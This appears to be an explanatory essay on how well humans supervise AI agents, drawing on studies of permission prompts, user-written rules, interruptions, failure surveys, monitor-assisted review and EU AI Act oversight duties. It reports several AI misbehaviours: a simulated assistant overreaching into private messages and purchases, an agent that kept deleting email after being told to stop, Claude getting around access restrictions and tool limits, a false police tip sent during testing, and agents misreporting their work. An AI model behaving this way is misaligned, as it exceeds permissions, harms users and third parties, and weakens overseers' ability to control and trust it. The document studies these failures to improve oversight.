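In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82% and 46% of the time. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were right just over half as often when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right.

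The radiologists could see the image, so they had the information they needed to disagree. Someone approving an agent's action is often in a worse position to judge it, because the proposal already contains the agent's reading of the request and the approval prompt may not show what the command will do.

### Setting rules in advance

Permission rules could spare people from repeated decisions. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested user-written rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and other errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach: they went beyond those tasks, such as trying to read private messages or buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

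One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. Members of the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time |
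|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because they used the rules to put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and "never" rules stopped 31.

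A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing that the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". That choice wasn't careless, since they couldn't know which actions would come up. "Ask" seemed cautious, but it protected them only if they refused when prompted, and most of them said yes.

It isn't clear why the group that wrote rules approved 67% of the overreach actions it saw, when the group that decided every action approved 40%. People who have just written rules may feel protected by them, but that is a guess. The groups also saw different prompts, because people who chose "never" were no longer asked about the actions that rule blocked. This can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of overreach got through in the rules group even when the blocked actions are counted.

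The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. The gap between the rules group and the group with a reviewing model was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also involved no real money or messages.

Some overreach is welcome. Among people who decided every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome. Without that action, the approval rates are 32% for people who decided every action, 40% for those with a reviewing model, and 61% for those with rules, so the order stays the same. Approvals are more likely to be real mistakes when people in the rules group had said beforehand that the assistant should never take the action. They approved 24 of the 56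 prompts about such actions.

The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the person, but people still approved them 46% of the time. Even perfect detection is of limited use if the person reviewing the flagged actions tends to approve them.

Rules also depend on software that can tell which actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan had a language model classify tools from their names and descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's labels failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The experiment with people used labels that Yan had already checked, so rules would probably work less well in real use than they did in that experiment.

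### Watching and interrupting

With experience, people approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

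Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves every action can reject a mistake at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten.

In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People therefore catch some misreadings by interrupting, but the data can't show how many they let pass.

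A person can interrupt an agent only while watching it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch in full, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns took more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. The most complex tasks therefore had less supervision, even though they leave the most room for misreading, but some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

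The agent can make up for some of this by stopping itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 13% of its pauses were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic acknowledges that it may not have paused at the right moments.

An interruption also has to stop the agent. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she had told it several times to stop. An agent has to interpret a stop message like any other text, but a control that ends the program doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation.

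### The failures that people expect to miss

People may be worst at noticing the errors that matter most. Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech sorted complaints about agents into 23 kinds, starting with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, which is probably an undercount because the model found only about two-thirds of the failures that human annotators found in a sample.

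Reddit posts can't show how common a failure is, because people tend to write about the striking ones. In July and August 2026, the researchers therefore asked 73 experienced users to each rate five kinds of failure, on scales from 1 to 5, for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The kinds rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice. The correlation between the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

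Bypassing a security control was among the most serious cases, with an average severity of 4.24. Taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work the agent hadn't done were also serious, and both were hard to notice. Asking for unneeded permission scored only 1.93 for severity.

The study asked 14 to 17 people about each kind of failure for their opinion of how easy it is to notice, but didn't test whether anyone noticed the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who could only imagine it did. Some of the correlation between seriousness and difficulty of noticing may therefore come from a general fear of things people can't see.

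Reports of experience have the opposite problem, because people can only report what they noticed. Of 16 people, 13 had encountered excessive flattery or apology, which is visible in the agent's replies. Only 1 of 14 had known an agent to expose private information. That failure may be rare, or users may usually see no sign of it, and a survey can't distinguish the two. The same difficulty applies to the coding logs, where developers' pushback prompted more than nine in ten of the visible fixes.

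People also have trouble recalling failures without prompting. Before seeing any examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure, and none mentioned flattery. A company that asks its staff whether an agent has caused problems will therefore hear about only a small and unrepresentative share of them.

People who had experienced a failure most often proposed clearer instructions as a longer-term change. Those whose agents had misreported their work tended to propose checking the work themselves. One participant had started reading the list of changed lines before accepting any code, "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Mittal and colleagues suggest designing software to show users such evidence. An agent could preview a consequential task, group its actions by goal while it works, and provide screenshots or a short replay at the end. They haven't tested whether this would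 help people catch more failures.

### A false tip to the police

A reviewer can check finished work without keeping an agent waiting, but someone still has to do the checking. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

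The police first heard about the tip 81 days after it was sent, when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the incident, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, who credits the detail to TechCrunch. The police found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, so it did little harm. The website's own check stopped it, although that check was not meant for supervising Claude.

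The tip was one of several cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and attributed most of them to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

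The police tip looks more like a misreading than a result of persistence, although the public account is too thin to be sure. As Fortune describes the task, filling in a form on a random page was close to what Claude was supposed to do, and the mistake was to do it where a detective might read the result. A reviewer might have missed this because a log entry showing that the form was submitted would look like a success to anyone who didn't check what the form was for.

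Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders even when no one is monitoring the tests, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

People can hardly review hundreds of millions of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

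A person would need about 77 working years to review the 9.2 million at one minute each. In practice, a model does most of the reviewing and people read what it flags. How well this works depends on how good the model is, and one of Anthropic's monitors had already let an incident through because it accepted the agent's own reasoning.

### What a monitor changes: a worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, except for two catch rates from Anthropic's test of permission prompts. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and 20 of them are based on a misreading. A monitor flags 40 actions, of which 16 are based on a misreading and 24 are harmless.

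A person who approves all 1,000 actions will be tired for most of them, so we assume they catch 5% of the misreadings. Someone who clicks through only 40 is less tired and catches 17%. A reviewer who has time to open the files and compare them with the request might catch half.

| What the person reviews | Misreadings among them | Share caught | Misreadings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions, quickly | 20 | 5% | 1 |
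| 40 random actions, carefully | 0.8 | 50% | 0.4 |
| The monitor's 40, quickly | 16 | 17% | 2.7 |
| The monitor's 40, carefully | 16 | 50% | 8 |

The monitor raises the share of misreadings among the actions under review from 2% to 40%, and it leaves the reviewer time to be careful. People who decided every action in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds for each. At that pace, 1,000 approvals take over two hours. The same time would allow more than three minutes for each of the 40 actions under review.

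The monitor also limits how many misreadings the reviewer can catch, because it misses four of them. If the monitor misreads the request in the same way as the agent, it could flag far fewer than 16. If only 4 of its 40 flags were misreadings, the careful reviewer would catch 2.

The monitor could instead block all 40 actions without asking anyone. That would stop 16 misreadings, twice as many as the careful reviewer stops, but also 24 actions that the user wanted. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked action does. It does little harm if the agent can find another way or ask the user a question, as Claude Code usually does after a block.

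A reviewer might do better or worse on real misreadings than on planted commands, so the totals matter less than the comparison. A company could replace the invented numbers with its own measurements by planting a few known errors among the day's actions.

### Can the law require supervision that works?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also give false assurance, because they let an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the planned oversight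 works.

The experiments with agents support his first point. They also show how false assurance could arise, since people in all three of Yan's groups reported a strong sense of control, including those who let 60% of the overreach through.

One reply is that these supervisors had little to go on except the system's own proposal. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff at a child-welfare hotline who used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records about the family, which gave them their own grounds for disagreeing.

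The hotline result is good evidence that oversight can work in a real job. But wrong suggestions misled the radiologists even though they also had independent information, the mammogram. Information and authority may be necessary but not enough. Reviewers who have neither can even make things worse, as when a stranger replaces a system's guess about someone's emotions with another guess. Green's proposal is consistent with the hotline result, because he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence.

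Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

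Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The amendments that delayed the rules on emotion recognition also delayed these duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. They would not normally cover a general-purpose agent that tidies someone's folders or inbox.

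Article 14 covers authority and the ability to stop a system fairly well. It is weaker on automation bias, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. It also sets no minimum share of errors supervisors must catch, so a provider could supply a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button without anyone testing whether people use them in time.
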